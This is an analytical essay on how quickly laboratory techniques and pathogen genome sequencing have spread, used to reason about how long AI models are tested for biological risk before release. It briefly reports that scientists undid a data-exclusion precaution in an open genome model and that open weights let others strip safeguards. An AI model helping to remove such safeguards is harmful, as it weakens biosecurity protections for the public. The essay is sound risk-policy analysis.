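# How fast pathogen-relevant capabilities spread, and how long AI models should be tested for biological risk before release

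## What is being timed, and why does the length of testing matter?

Before releasing a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, a developer can test whether it would help someone study, make or change a disease-causing organism. This pre-release evaluation covers the model's abilities and safeguards, and ends before anyone other than the developer and its chosen testers gets access. It is part of biosecurity, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines mainly as preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. Evaluators look for pathogen-relevant capabilities, meaning knowledge, data, tools or skills that make work on disease-causing organisms easier. A vaccine laboratory and an attacker may want the same capability, so a developer can seldom decide what to do from a test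 result alone.

How long testing should last depends partly on how quickly laboratory techniques spread without AI. These techniques start with a few specialists and later reach people with less training and money, sometimes after decades. A model adds little danger if it lets people do something they would have managed within a year anyway. If it gives them that ability ten years early, testing matters far more.

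### Four clocks

It is easy to run together four intervals that start and stop at different moments.

The baseline is the time a capability would take to spread without the model being tested. Nobody can observe it directly, because after release the capability spreads with the model available. Analysts therefore estimate it from past diffusion intervals, meaning the number of years between the first demonstration of a technique and its use by a specified, less specialised group.

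How long testing takes depends partly on the kind of test. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) lists automated question sets, "red-teaming" (in which people or other models try to draw out harmful behaviour) and randomised trials in which people attempt a task with or without the model. The trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as an internet search. A computer can mark a question set quickly, but researchers running a trial have to recruit volunteers and wait for them to finish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a thorough and timely evaluation also depends partly on preparation and resources.

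Part of the testing time goes on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Chan and colleagues point out that a model can perform better with software that lets it plan and use outside tools than it does alone. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, similarly criticizes standard comparisons of coding ability for using simple set-ups that leave out the tools developers train their models to use. Testers in a hurry can therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability when they merely failed to elicit it.

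Defenders also need time to act on what a test finds. They might need to update the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, validate a diagnostic test or run a public-health exercise. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, call this time the embargo window. It runs from when a developer knows enough to worry until the model's wide release. They expect biological risk assessment to take weeks or months, longer than many software flaws take to analyse and patch.

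In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses a wider term, "adaptation buffer", for the time between when the most advanced models first gain an ability and when it becomes generally available from any source. One developer can close an embargo window by releasing its model, but the buffer lasts until cheap equivalents exist. Toner expects that to happen fast, since a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Work done during the buffer falls under what *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls adaptation, which means reducing the harm that follows from a given level of spread.

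That leaves the rival's lag, the time until another developer releases a similar model. It can be only weeks among companies that keep their models on their own servers. Three competing developers released Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) and GPT-5.4 (5 March) within 28 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, lists the three models within two points of one another on its index of general capability.

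Models that anyone can download lag behind the most advanced models, but estimates of the lag vary. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months on its index. Its *Open-weight models* page gives about seven months on a narrower test, which covers reasoning about furniture assembly, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses about eight months. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. These figures give a rough idea of how long one developer's restraint might remain effective, but none of them measures biological skills, for which the lag could be shorter or longer.

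A developer can lengthen its tests and hold back its model, but it has no control over the baseline and little control over its rivals. It can help defenders only by telling them early.

### What "available" means at each stage

"Available" can mean several things when applied to a laboratory technique. In *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (2024, first published in a journal in 2019), Jackson, Sumner and colleagues traced 22 techniques from their invention and rated the skill each one required as it matured. The highest level requires several people with postgraduate or industrial experience, and the next level down still requires experience of that kind. "Medium" skill means a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and "low" skill means nothing beyond secondary-school biology. They rated cost separately, because a technique can become easy while staying expensive.

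DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA, passed through the stages in the years below. The years come from adding the study's intervals to 1977, the year it gives for the invention.

| Stage of access | What "available" means there | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Other specialist laboratories | Experts can repeat the published work | 1978 |
| People with a degree | Graduates can do it, with products on the market to help | 1986 |
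| People with school biology | Beginners can do it, for instance in a taught class | 1992 |
| Customers of a paid service | The buyer needs money and hardly any laboratory skill | 1993 |

The date in the third row may be too early as a guide to what a beginner working alone could do. Jackson and colleagues treated teaching in a university or school laboratory as evidence that people with few resources could use a technique, and for DNA sequencing the first university class and the "low skill" rating fall in the same year. A student in a class has a teacher, working equipment and an exercise that somebody else has already debugged, none of which a beginner alone has. The paid service has a different limitation, because customers can skip the bench work but may still be unable to afford the price.

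In *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability*, Koen Beumer (2021) objected to the title of Jackson and colleagues' study. He argued that democratising a technology means giving the public a say in its development and governance, which wide availability does not do. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had meant only availability to people with limited resources and training, which is the sense that matters for timing tests.

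*Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security* concludes that much of biotechnology can no longer be confined to graduate-trained scientists in funded institutions. But people who have access to biotechnology can still fail to use it successfully. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes how amateur groups in London and Manchester struggled with pipetting, the transfer of small, measured volumes of liquid, when they tried routine DNA work. They lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

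*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, which a chatbot may do little to teach. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could put into words but haven't bothered to record. "Communal" knowledge arises where several specialisms meet. Sandbrink thought that AI assistants could eventually supply much of the weak and communal kinds. If so, a model would shorten some stages in the spread of capabilities from experts to beginners and leave others about as long as before.

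### How a release could move a capability forward

Suppose a developer had finished an AI tutor for DNA sequencing in January 1988, good enough for a beginner with school biology to succeed immediately. By then, specialists had been sequencing DNA for ten years and graduates for two, but without the tutor, beginners would have had to wait until 1992. Releasing it would have given beginners access four years earlier, without creating a new technique.

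Suppose also that testing the tutor takes three months, that legislators need eighteen months to write privacy rules for genetic data, and that a rival will have a similar tutor ready in eight months. A developer that releases as soon as the test ends gives beginners access in April 1988, fifteen months before the rules are ready. If the developer waits the full eighteen months, beginners still get access in September, when the rival releases its tutor. Legislators then have eight months before access begins, and the developer's last ten months of waiting give them no more time.

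Other assumptions change the result. The rival might agree to wait too. Or it might need to study the first tutor to build its own, so its eight months would start only when the first tutor was released. If schools had already planned to teach sequencing in the spring of 1988, a long embargo would have delayed the tutor for almost no gain in safety. By 1993, sequencing was sold as a service, so a tutor for bench work would have mattered less to anyone with money than a model that helped them choose a supplier and interpret the results.

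The tutor would not help everyone equally. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts in the field are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A single figure for acceleration would hide these differences, and a test that recruits only novices could miss the group whose access increases most.

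### Two kinds of model, two kinds of release

The tutor stands for a general language model, which is trained mostly on text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot. Biological AI models are trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that language models mainly make existing abilities available to more people, whereas biological design tools mainly extend what sophisticated users can do. He called these risks largely speculative and expected the two kinds of model to converge. In 2024, Pannu and colleagues already saw early signs of language models helping users operate biological models.

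An established technique has a date of invention and a record of spread, so past diffusion is a reasonable guide to when people would have learned it without a language model. If a biological model makes possible something no specialist could do before, there is no earlier demonstration to count from. Past cases can then help estimate how fast the new ability might spread afterwards, but not when people would have had it without the model.

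How a model is released matters at least as much. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls. If a problem appears after release, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or switch the model off, although it cannot take back what users have already learned. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that make the model work. Later corrections do not reach downloaded copies, and Sandbrink notes that publication lets others remove the model's safeguards and circulate the altered version. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that left certain viral genomes out of the training data for an open genome model as a precaution. Other scientists undid the precaution within a few weeks.

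Open release is common among biological AI tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 advanced tools it examined closely, 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The developer of a hosted model can keep testing after release and correct some of its mistakes, but problems missed before an open-weight model is released remain in every copy, which is a good reason to test it for longer.

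### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, observed that people can steer a technology easily early on, when they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Trump and colleagues apply this dilemma to biological AI and argue that the time between the two stages is shrinking, because a capability can spread through scientific collaborations before most institutions know it exists.

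Pre-release testing is an attempt to learn some of what would otherwise emerge only after release, while the developer still controls the model. A few weeks with selected testers will not reveal everything that a large and inventive public would find, and each extra week of the same tests reveals less than the one before.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's thought, which includes several responses to it. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning easy to correct once they prove wrong. He also recommended keeping options open and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error. On that view, longer testing and a more reversible release can partly substitute for each other. A developer that first gives a small group access to a hosted model, watches what happens and then widens access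 can accept more uncertainty at the start than one that publishes the weights on the first day.

Waiting also has drawbacks, so testing for as long as possible is a poor answer. Ee and Kraprayoon, writing about cybersecurity, note that waiting delays useful and even lifesaving innovations, makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, and sharpens the divide between people with access and people without. Trump and colleagues add that a developer can use a pause to protect itself from competitors or liability, and that a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to fix problems. Three months in which screening teams update their tools may improve safety more than a year in which the model sits unused.

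## How long do laboratory techniques take to reach people with little training?

The 22 techniques that Jackson and colleagues traced typically took 12 or 13 years to reach people with little training. The team forecasts a much shorter time for newer techniques, under 4.5 years for one invented in 2020 and under 3.5 years for one invented in 2030. This forecast extends a trend that may partly reflect which techniques the team was able to study, so it needs a closer look before anyone uses it as a baseline for testing AI models.

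### How the study worked

The team worked at Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They picked techniques that molecular and cell biologists now use widely. The oldest is protein purification, which they date to 1937, and the newest is CRISPR gene editing, from 2012. They searched scientific papers, government reports, company histories and university course materials for the year each technique was first demonstrated. They also looked for the years in which another laboratory repeated it, someone made it work in a different biological system, a company sold kits or equipment for it, a company offered to do the work for a fee, and a university taught it in a laboratory class.

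Those dates are on record, but the team used its own judgement to rate the skill and money each technique required at each milestone. It then counted the years until the rating dropped. For money, "very high" means access to several existing laboratories and "high" means access to one. "Medium" means enough to buy some equipment without access to a facility, and "low" means no facility.

The table gives the median wait, in years from invention, and the team's forecasts. The last column, R², is the share of the variation in waits, on the team's logarithmic scale, that the year of invention accounts for. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit, and 0 would mean no relationship.

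| Milestone | Median wait | Forecast, invented 2020 | Forecast, invented 2030 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated in another laboratory | 1 | – | – | – |
| Working in another biological system | 3 | – | – | – |
| Kits or equipment on sale | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| Medium skill | 7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Medium money | 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
| University laboratory class | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
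| Low money | 12 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Low skill | 13 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.63 |
| Paid service | 16 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

These figures come from the manuscript. The version that Jackson and colleagues published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2019 has the same headline forecasts.

Other specialist laboratories repeated 17 of the 22 techniques within a year and all of them within four. Nearly all the delay came as techniques spread from specialists to beginners, and its length varied widely. Mammalian cell culture took 40 years to reach beginners, while CRISPR took four. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA, and phage display, which finds proteins that stick to a chosen target, both date from 1985, but PCR reached people with school biology in six years and phage display in 24.

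The ratings depend heavily on two of the recorded milestones. In 11 of the 17 techniques with a "low skill" date, that date is also the year of the first university class, so for much of the study, "reached beginners" means "was taught in a class". In 13 of the 22, the "medium skill" date is the year kits or equipment went on sale. Jackson and colleagues were reassured that their judged and recorded milestones show similar trends. But if the team often lowered a rating because a class or kit had appeared, the two sets of dates would agree anyway, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are right.

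### From the record to a forecast

To get from past waits to future ones, the team fitted an exponential curve, in which the wait shrinks by a constant proportion each year. The curve for low skill works out as:

years to reach beginners ≈ 12.4 × ½^((year of invention − 1980) ÷ 26)

A technique invented in 1980 would therefore take 12.4 years to reach people with little training. The expected wait halves with every 26 years in invention date, which gives the forecast of 4.3 years for a technique invented in 2020. The curve for paid services is steeper, with the wait halving about every 16 years.

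The team preferred this curve to a straight line because it fitted better. The curve also never reaches zero, which is sensible, but it has no minimum above zero, even though writing a course and manufacturing a kit must take some time. It predicts that by 2030 companies will sell products 1.2 years after a technique's invention.

Jackson and colleagues drew 95 per cent confidence bands around their curves and noted that the bands widen towards the present. The bands show the uncertainty about the average wait, and the wait for a single technique can fall well outside them. Rerunning the low-skill regression on the manuscript's 17 waits reproduces the 4.3-year estimate, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 2.6 to 7.2 years for the average. For a single technique invented in 2020, the range is about 1.5 to 12 years. An analyst who wants a baseline for one capability needs the wider range.

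If the forecasts are right, graduates will be able to use a technique from 2020 after less than two years, so an AI model could bring their access forward by less than two years. It could bring beginners' access forward by as much as four years.

### Is the acceleration real?

The study has a selection problem because it includes only techniques that spread, and recent ones could be included only if they spread fast. Suppose a technique from 2005 will become ordinary in 2035. A team choosing widely used techniques in 2018 would have had no reason to pick it, and even if they had, they could not have recorded how long it took to become ordinary, because that had not happened yet.

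Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021; a different Jackson) explains it with deaths from COVID-19. Suppose researchers collect records of everyone who had died by 5 April 2020 and measure the time from first symptoms to death. Someone who fell ill on 20 March is in the sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within five. Patients who fell ill later will therefore appear to die faster, even if the disease has not changed.

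The same thing can happen with techniques. In a hypothetical case, every technique is equally likely to take any whole number of years from 1 to 20 to reach beginners, regardless of when it was invented, so the spread never speeds up. A team ends its study in 2018 and averages the waits that have finished by then.

| Year of invention | Longest wait the team could record | Average recorded wait | Share of techniques recorded |
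|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 20 years | 10.5 years | 100% |
| 2000 | 18 years | 9.5 years | 90% |
| 2006 | 12 years | 6.5 years | 60% |
| 2012 | 6 years | 3.5 years | 30% |

The team would miss the slowest 70 per cent of the techniques from 2012, and so would wrongly report that waits had fallen by two-thirds since 1980.

This truncation bias is most serious in the kind of analysis that Jackson and colleagues ran. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* points out that truncation can have a negligible effect across a whole outbreak and still matter when time is used as a predictor, because it barely affects early cases but strongly affects recent ones. In the Gryphon regressions, the year of invention is the only predictor. A high R² does not rule out the bias. Seaman and colleagues warn that a model can fit the observed waits perfectly and still be unreliable for waits longer than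 the study could have observed.

The data are also very thin for recent techniques. The manuscript has no low-skill date for two gene-editing methods that came before CRISPR, zinc-finger nucleases (2001) and TALENs (2010), because the team found no evidence that either reached that milestone. Beginners may have used these methods without leaving a record, or may never have taken them up because CRISPR arrived. The regression omits both, which leaves CRISPR, perhaps the most celebrated success in recent biology, as the only low-skill point after 2000. Leaving CRISPR out raises the forecast for 2020 only from 4.3 to 4.7 years, but including the two missing methods could change it more if they took a long time to reach beginners.

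Jackson and colleagues acknowledged the selection problem but called it minor because the trend holds across the whole period. They also cited the economists Comin and Hobijn, who found a similar acceleration in technologies from steam engines to the internet.

This reply has some merit. Truncation cannot explain why techniques from the 1970s spread faster than those from the 1940s, since both had decades to show up in the record. A rough check is to count how many techniques reached beginners within 18 years of being invented, which covers every technique on the list invented by 2000 and removes the older ones' head start. In the manuscript's data, only one of the seven techniques invented before 1970 reached beginners in that time, compared with five of the seven from 1973 to 1989 and all five from 1991 to 2000. The check does not correct for how the team chose its list, which still leaves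 out any technique from the 1990s that has yet to catch on. But a rise from one in seven to five in five is hard to explain by selection alone, and beginners probably did gain access to new techniques faster in the 1990s than in the 1950s.

Truncation could affect the forecasts more than the direction of the trend, because the forecasts depend on how steep the trend is. The nine techniques from 1978 or earlier with a low-skill date each had at least 40 years to reach beginners before the study closed, so truncation can have had little effect on them. A curve fitted to those nine alone halves every 37 years instead of every 26, and its forecast for 2020 is 6.8 years. Nine points are too few to trust that number, or even to be confident that the slope is real. Still, the result suggests that "minor" fairly describes truncation's effect on the direction of the trend but understates its effect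 on the forecasts.

A different error may have the opposite effect, making waits look longer than they were. When the team could not find the earliest evidence of a milestone, it recorded a later year. Jackson and colleagues concluded that their forecasts might be too slow. Neither bias has been estimated, so it is unclear which is larger. A study could avoid the selection problem by following every new method published in a given year, such as 1995, including those that failed. Seaman and colleagues describe that kind of sample as ideal for diseases but acknowledge that researchers often cannot get it.

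### Why falling prices are not the same as access

Prices have a longer and more detailed record than skill does. In 2000 Rob Carlson, then a research fellow in Berkeley, began collecting figures on DNA sequencing (reading DNA) and DNA synthesis (writing it). Carlson (2022) recalls that he had to telephone people for rough estimates and search journal articles and technical notes. One reviewer of his 2003 paper objected that they were "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". Carlson's graphs of the figures became known as Carlson curves.

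Carlson stopped tracking sequencing costs long ago and refers others to the series from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). According to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, which draws on that series, the cost of reading a human genome fell about 180,000-fold, from over $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022. The series shown in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* stops in 2022, so later figures come mostly from companies that sell sequencing machines. Illumina (2025) put the price at around $200. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced supplies that it said would allow a $60 genome.

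Writing DNA has become cheaper too, though unevenly. In Carlson's table, the price of a synthetic gene fell from $4 per base (one chemical letter) in 2003 to 2 cents in 2017. The price of short strands, which manufacturers join to make genes, fell only from 15 cents per base to 5. An update on Carlson's blog, synthesis (2025), explains that manufacturers can now build genes from strands made in tiny volumes on arrays. People in the industry quote anything from a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth of a dollar per base for those strands, and Carlson found the figures hard to pin down. synthesis (2014) had already reported that useful data were getting harder to find.

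The history of sequencing shows that a technique's price can fall sharply long after people with little training can use it, so these curves are not a measure of how fast biology is opening up to everyone. By the Gryphon ratings, sequencing reached people with school biology and little money in 1992, yet a human genome still cost more than $95 million nine years later. Both figures are reasonable because a student in a class reads a short stretch of DNA, while a genome centre reads three billion bases. Most of the fall in price came after 2008, when the centres changed machines. By then the Gryphon skill rating had been at its lowest level for about 16 years, so the fall in price affected how much DNA people could read far more than it affected who could read a short stretch.

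The largest users also get the lowest price. NHGRI measures costs at big sequencing centres that it funds, and it spreads the cost of their instruments over three years. It leaves out quality control, managing individual projects and most of the analysis needed to interpret the raw data. Ultima says one of its machines can sequence up to 60,000 genomes a year. At $60 each, a customer would have to spend $3.6 million a year to run it at full capacity.

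DNA synthesis prices often don't cover the seller's costs. Carlson says that some companies sold DNA at a loss to attract other business, and that many went bankrupt or were absorbed by larger firms. He therefore warns that prices can rise when sellers can no longer afford the losses or when competition shrinks, and he sees no law that makes them fall.

Once DNA is cheap, further price drops help less and less. A gene of 1,000 bases would have cost $4,000 at Carlson's 2003 price and $20 at his 2017 price. Another halving would save $10, which is little compared with the cost of a laboratory and someone who knows how to work in it. When British amateur biologists interviewed for *Envisioning grassroots science* described opening up biology, they talked about start-up costs, research infrastructure, courses and hands-on learning.

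### Buying the result instead

Someone who cannot do the work may be able to pay for it. Jackson and colleagues thought this could soon be the faster route. Their data give dates for both a paid service and a low-skill rating for 14 techniques. Of the eight invented before 1985, seven could be done by beginners before anyone sold them as a service. Of the six invented from 1985 onwards, the service came first for five and in the same year for the other. Companies were offering CRISPR editing for a fee two years after its invention, while it took four years to be rated low-skill.

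If the forecasts hold, a technique introduced in 2020 will be available as a paid service about two years before beginners can perform it. Paid services also have the strongest trend in the study, with an R² of 0.81, but the selection problem applies to them as well, because the regression excludes methods that no company ever sold.

Services now cover more than single techniques. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* listed outsourcing among the issues most relevant within five years. It described "cloud labs", where customers use robotic equipment over the internet, and other service laboratories that let organisations avoid building their own facilities and expertise. Some services now aim at the general public. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling whole-genome sequencing with an AI system to interpret it for $599. That is three times the price Illumina gave a year earlier,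 and the difference gives some idea of the cost of making sequencing usable by untrained buyers.

Paid services provide limited access. The buyer has to know what to order and what to do with the result, and can get only what a company chooses to sell. The seller can also ask who the customer is and refuse an order, whereas a scientist who publishes a protocol cannot screen its readers. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* as part of a programme to create a shared international system for screening DNA orders. Benchtop machines complicate that plan because a laboratory that makes its own DNA doesn't need to order it. A baseline that assumes paid access should therefore specify whether the service would accept the customer.

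### Why common techniques may be a poor guide to pathogen work

All 22 techniques are general tools with large markets. Students, brewers and cancer researchers can all use PCR, for example. Jackson and colleagues note that demand supports service companies. Work specific to a dangerous organism has far fewer customers. Companies have less reason to make a kit for it, and universities are unlikely to teach it to undergraduates. Because the low-skill date often coincides with the first university class, the Gryphon method might never record such work as having reached beginners, even if some of them could do it.

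Rules slow pathogen work further. Governments can restrict who holds certain organisms, and companies can screen orders. General techniques such as DNA sequencing never faced these delays. Governments can also tighten or relax the controls, so the time one technique took to spread under past rules may be a bad guide to how long the next will take.

A project also has to wait until people can do every technique it needs. By the Gryphon ratings, beginners could do PCR from 1991 and sequencing from 1992, but phage display only from 2009, so a harmless project that needs all three would have been out of their reach until at least 2009. The median wait for a single technique would badly underestimate the wait for the whole project. It also leaves out the tacit knowledge needed to make the techniques work together.

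Other factors suggest that the wait could be shorter. People who already work with pathogens can adopt a general technique as soon as it is useful to them, and the median time for specialists to get a technique working in another biological system was only three years. A new application may also just combine techniques that beginners can already perform or buy, in which case most of the usual wait is already over. Information such as a genome sequence can spread faster still, since anyone can copy it once it is public.

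A median time is less useful to a security agency than to a company planning when to sell a kit, because the agency worries about the earliest misuse. One unusually capable person could misuse a technique long before most people with the same training could. That person would be unlikely to publish the result, so the sources that the Gryphon team searched would not show it.

The forecast of about four years is more likely to be too short than too long for beginners attempting work specific to a pathogen, but it is probably too long for trained specialists adapting a general technique.

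## How quickly have pathogen genomes been read, shared and analysed?

Genome sequencing is better documented than most pathogen research because laboratories, databases and journals all date the sequences. In the early 1990s, the fastest specialist team needed about a year to read the smallpox virus's genome. In January 2020, a team in Shanghai read the genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in about two days. Routine samples move far more slowly. Influenza viruses collected in 2019 took an average of 98 days to get from swab to shared database.

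Before a pathogen's genome sequence can protect anyone, a laboratory has to sequence a sample and release the result, and someone has to use it, for instance to design a diagnostic test or choose a vaccine strain. The five well-known cases below show how long each of these three stages took.

| Virus | Start of work to sequence | Sequence to public release | Release to first public-health use |
|---|---|---|---|
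| Smallpox | About a year (May 1991 to mid-1992) | A few months, to a conference talk | About two years, to a decision on the remaining stocks |
| 1918 influenza | Nine or ten years (to 2005) | Published in October 2005 | About four years, to the 2009 vaccination campaign |
| SARS | 12 days or less (April 2003) | Almost none | Tests were already in use |
| Ebola in Guinea | Under six weeks from first alarm to publication (March to April 2014) | Included in the previous column | Tests were already in use |
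| SARS-CoV-2 | About two days (3 to 5 January 2020) | Six days | Two days, to a published test protocol |

### Five genomes, five starting points

The smallpox project began as a way to keep a record of a virus that governments meant to destroy. In December 1990 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee set a deadline of December 1993 for destroying the last official stocks, in Moscow and Atlanta, and approved a Soviet and an American project to read the genome before then. According to *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017), WHO inspectors visited the Soviet laboratory in May 1991, and its scientists finished reading the genome by the middle of 1992. Sergei Shchelkunov ran that laboratory, so this is a participant's account. The Americans read a second strain a year later and published it in December 1993, in *Potential virulence determinants in terminal regions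 of variola smallpox virus genome* (Massung, Esposito and colleagues, 1993).

The Soviet team's strain came from a 1967 outbreak in India. The sequence was finished 25 years after the sample was taken, but only about one year after the inspection. The shorter figure is the only useful one for judging sequencing speed, because the virus spent most of the 25 years in storage. The finishing date is also debatable, because the Indian strain's sequence still lacked a small region at each end, according to a 1999 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Someone who counts only full sequences could therefore date the first smallpox genome to 1993.

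The sequence was mainly intended to help decide what to do with the smallpox stocks. The Scientist's *Poxvirus Research Advances May Stay Stock Destruction* reported that the committee was waiting for the American sequence before deciding, and in September 1994 the committee postponed the destruction. The laboratory that had read the first genome produced a test for patients much later. In *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (2022), Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov write that Russia registered their institute's first kit for telling smallpox from related viruses in October 2011. The 19 years between the genome and the kit are a poor guide to how hard such a test is to make, because nobody had caught smallpox naturally since 1977 and there was little hurry.

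Sequencing the 1918 influenza virus took years, mostly because of the condition of the sample. No one had isolated the virus during the pandemic, and only small fragments of it remained, in preserved autopsy tissue. *1918 Influenza*, a review of the pandemic, dates the start of the work to 1995. The National Museum of Health and Medicine's *Closing in on a Killer* gives 1996, and Science News' *Killer Findings* calls it a nine-year effort. The team published one complete gene in 1999 and another in 2000, according to *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War*, and the whole genome in 2005. By then, other laboratories had sequenced the larger SARS genome in days, from fresh material.

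According to the museum's history, "scientific and historical data" from 1918 steered the 2009 influenza vaccination campaign towards young adults. The four years in the table come from this account, but the genome may be only part of the explanation, because doctors had known from death records for decades that the 1918 virus killed many young adults.

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, began spreading in November 2002. On 14 April 2003 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC (2003)) announced that it had sequenced the virus, 12 days after a team of ten scientists began. A Canadian group had finished a few days earlier, after what the trade magazine BioSpectrum counted as six days' work. According to the Genome Sciences Centre's *SARS-associated Coronavirus* (2003), the Canadians put their raw data online on 12 April and the finished genome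 on 29 April. Their paper, *The Genome sequence of the SARS-associated coronavirus* (2003), appeared online on 1 May, so using the journal date would put public access 19 days too late.

Even in an emergency, a laboratory may take longer to release a sequence than to read it. After another researcher's test identified the virus as a coronavirus, scientists at Washington University in St. Louis sequenced it to learn how it differed from known ones. According to WashU, they received samples on a Friday, finished sequencing by Monday and sent out the data the following Friday.

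Laboratories already had some diagnostic tests for SARS when its genome was sequenced. CIDRAP News' *SARS virus genetic map will lead to better tests, speed vaccine* (2003) reported that health officials expected the sequence to improve them. *Advancing Laboratory Diagnostics for Future Pandemics* cites a WHO judgement that the three methods available in April 2003 were of limited effectiveness, partly because patients carried little virus in the first week of illness, which a better sequence could not change.

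Getting the tests to patients took further steps. According to *SARS Surveillance during Emergency Public Health Response, United States, March–July 2003*, the CDC at first did all the American testing itself. It later supplied tests to state laboratories, and had to write consent forms because the tests were unlicensed. Health departments also had to wait 21 days before taking a final blood sample to check for antibodies. In July the CDC extended the wait to 28 days because some patients produced antibodies later than expected. This was more than twice as long as the CDC's sequencing project had taken. *Real-Time Polymerase Chain Reaction for Detecting SARS Coronavirus, Beijing, 2003* (Zhai, Briese and colleagues, 2004) describes using a test on more than 700 clinical samples in Beijing.

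Ebola was a known virus when it reached Guinea, so laboratories could test for it before anyone had read the new strain's genome. Local health officials raised the alarm on 10 March 2014, a French laboratory confirmed Ebola within two weeks, and the investigators published three genomes on 16 April. That summer a team working in Sierra Leone and the United States read 99 genomes from 78 patients and made them public before its paper appeared in late August. These genomes mainly helped to trace how the virus spread. In 2015 scientists in Guinea using portable sequencers could produce results within 24 hours of receiving a positive sample. Pronyk, de Alwis and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing pathogen genomics in resource-limited settings*, note that such devices need little extra laboratory infrastructure.

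COVID-19 produced the shortest times of the five. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai received a patient sample on 3 January 2020 and had a genome on 5 January. His colleague Edward Holmes posted it online on 11 January. On 13 January, the WHO published a test protocol from a Berlin laboratory, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine with government scientists. The Berlin group was this fast partly because it had begun with the related SARS virus, before the new genome was public. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March.

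The genome could have been released even earlier. Documents published by a US House committee in 2024 show that a researcher in Beijing submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, the main American sequence database, on 28 December 2019. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, received no answer and never published the entry. A similar sequence became public two weeks later, a delay that faster sequencing machines would not have shortened.

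### Why routine sequences take months

Famous outbreaks get the best laboratories' full attention, so they may not show how quickly sequences are usually shared. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) measured the delay for thousands of ordinary samples of A/H3N2, a common type of seasonal influenza. It used sequences of the gene for the surface protein that vaccines target, and counted the days from each sample's collection to its submission to GISAID, the database that WHO's influenza laboratories use.

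| Sequences | Mean delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza A/H3N2, 2019 | 98 days | 74 days |
| Influenza A/H3N2, 2022 | 76 days | 62 days |
| SARS-CoV-2, by 2021 | About a month | – |

Of the 11,222 influenza sequences from 2019, laboratories submitted 11 per cent within four weeks and 36 per cent within eight. The mean submission time is well above the median because some sequences arrived very late.

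Sequencing machines cannot explain most of this. The gene has about 1,700 letters, and two laboratories had read the nearly 30,000 letters of the SARS genome within a fortnight 16 years earlier. Portable machines had also been giving same-day Ebola results in Guinea since 2015. Huddleston and Bedford attribute the shorter COVID-19 delay to emergency funding and to sustained work by public health organisations to improve sequencing practices. They add that delays can be strongly correlated among sequences from the same laboratories, as one would expect if local routines for shipping, batching and approving data determined the delays.

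This evidence is indirect because the study did not break the 98 days into stages. The delay may have included transport, waiting for enough samples to fill a sequencing run, and checking or permission. The comparison with COVID-19 is also uncontrolled, since governments changed funding, staffing and priorities at the same time. But these were all institutional changes, and together they were associated with a delay about a third as long.

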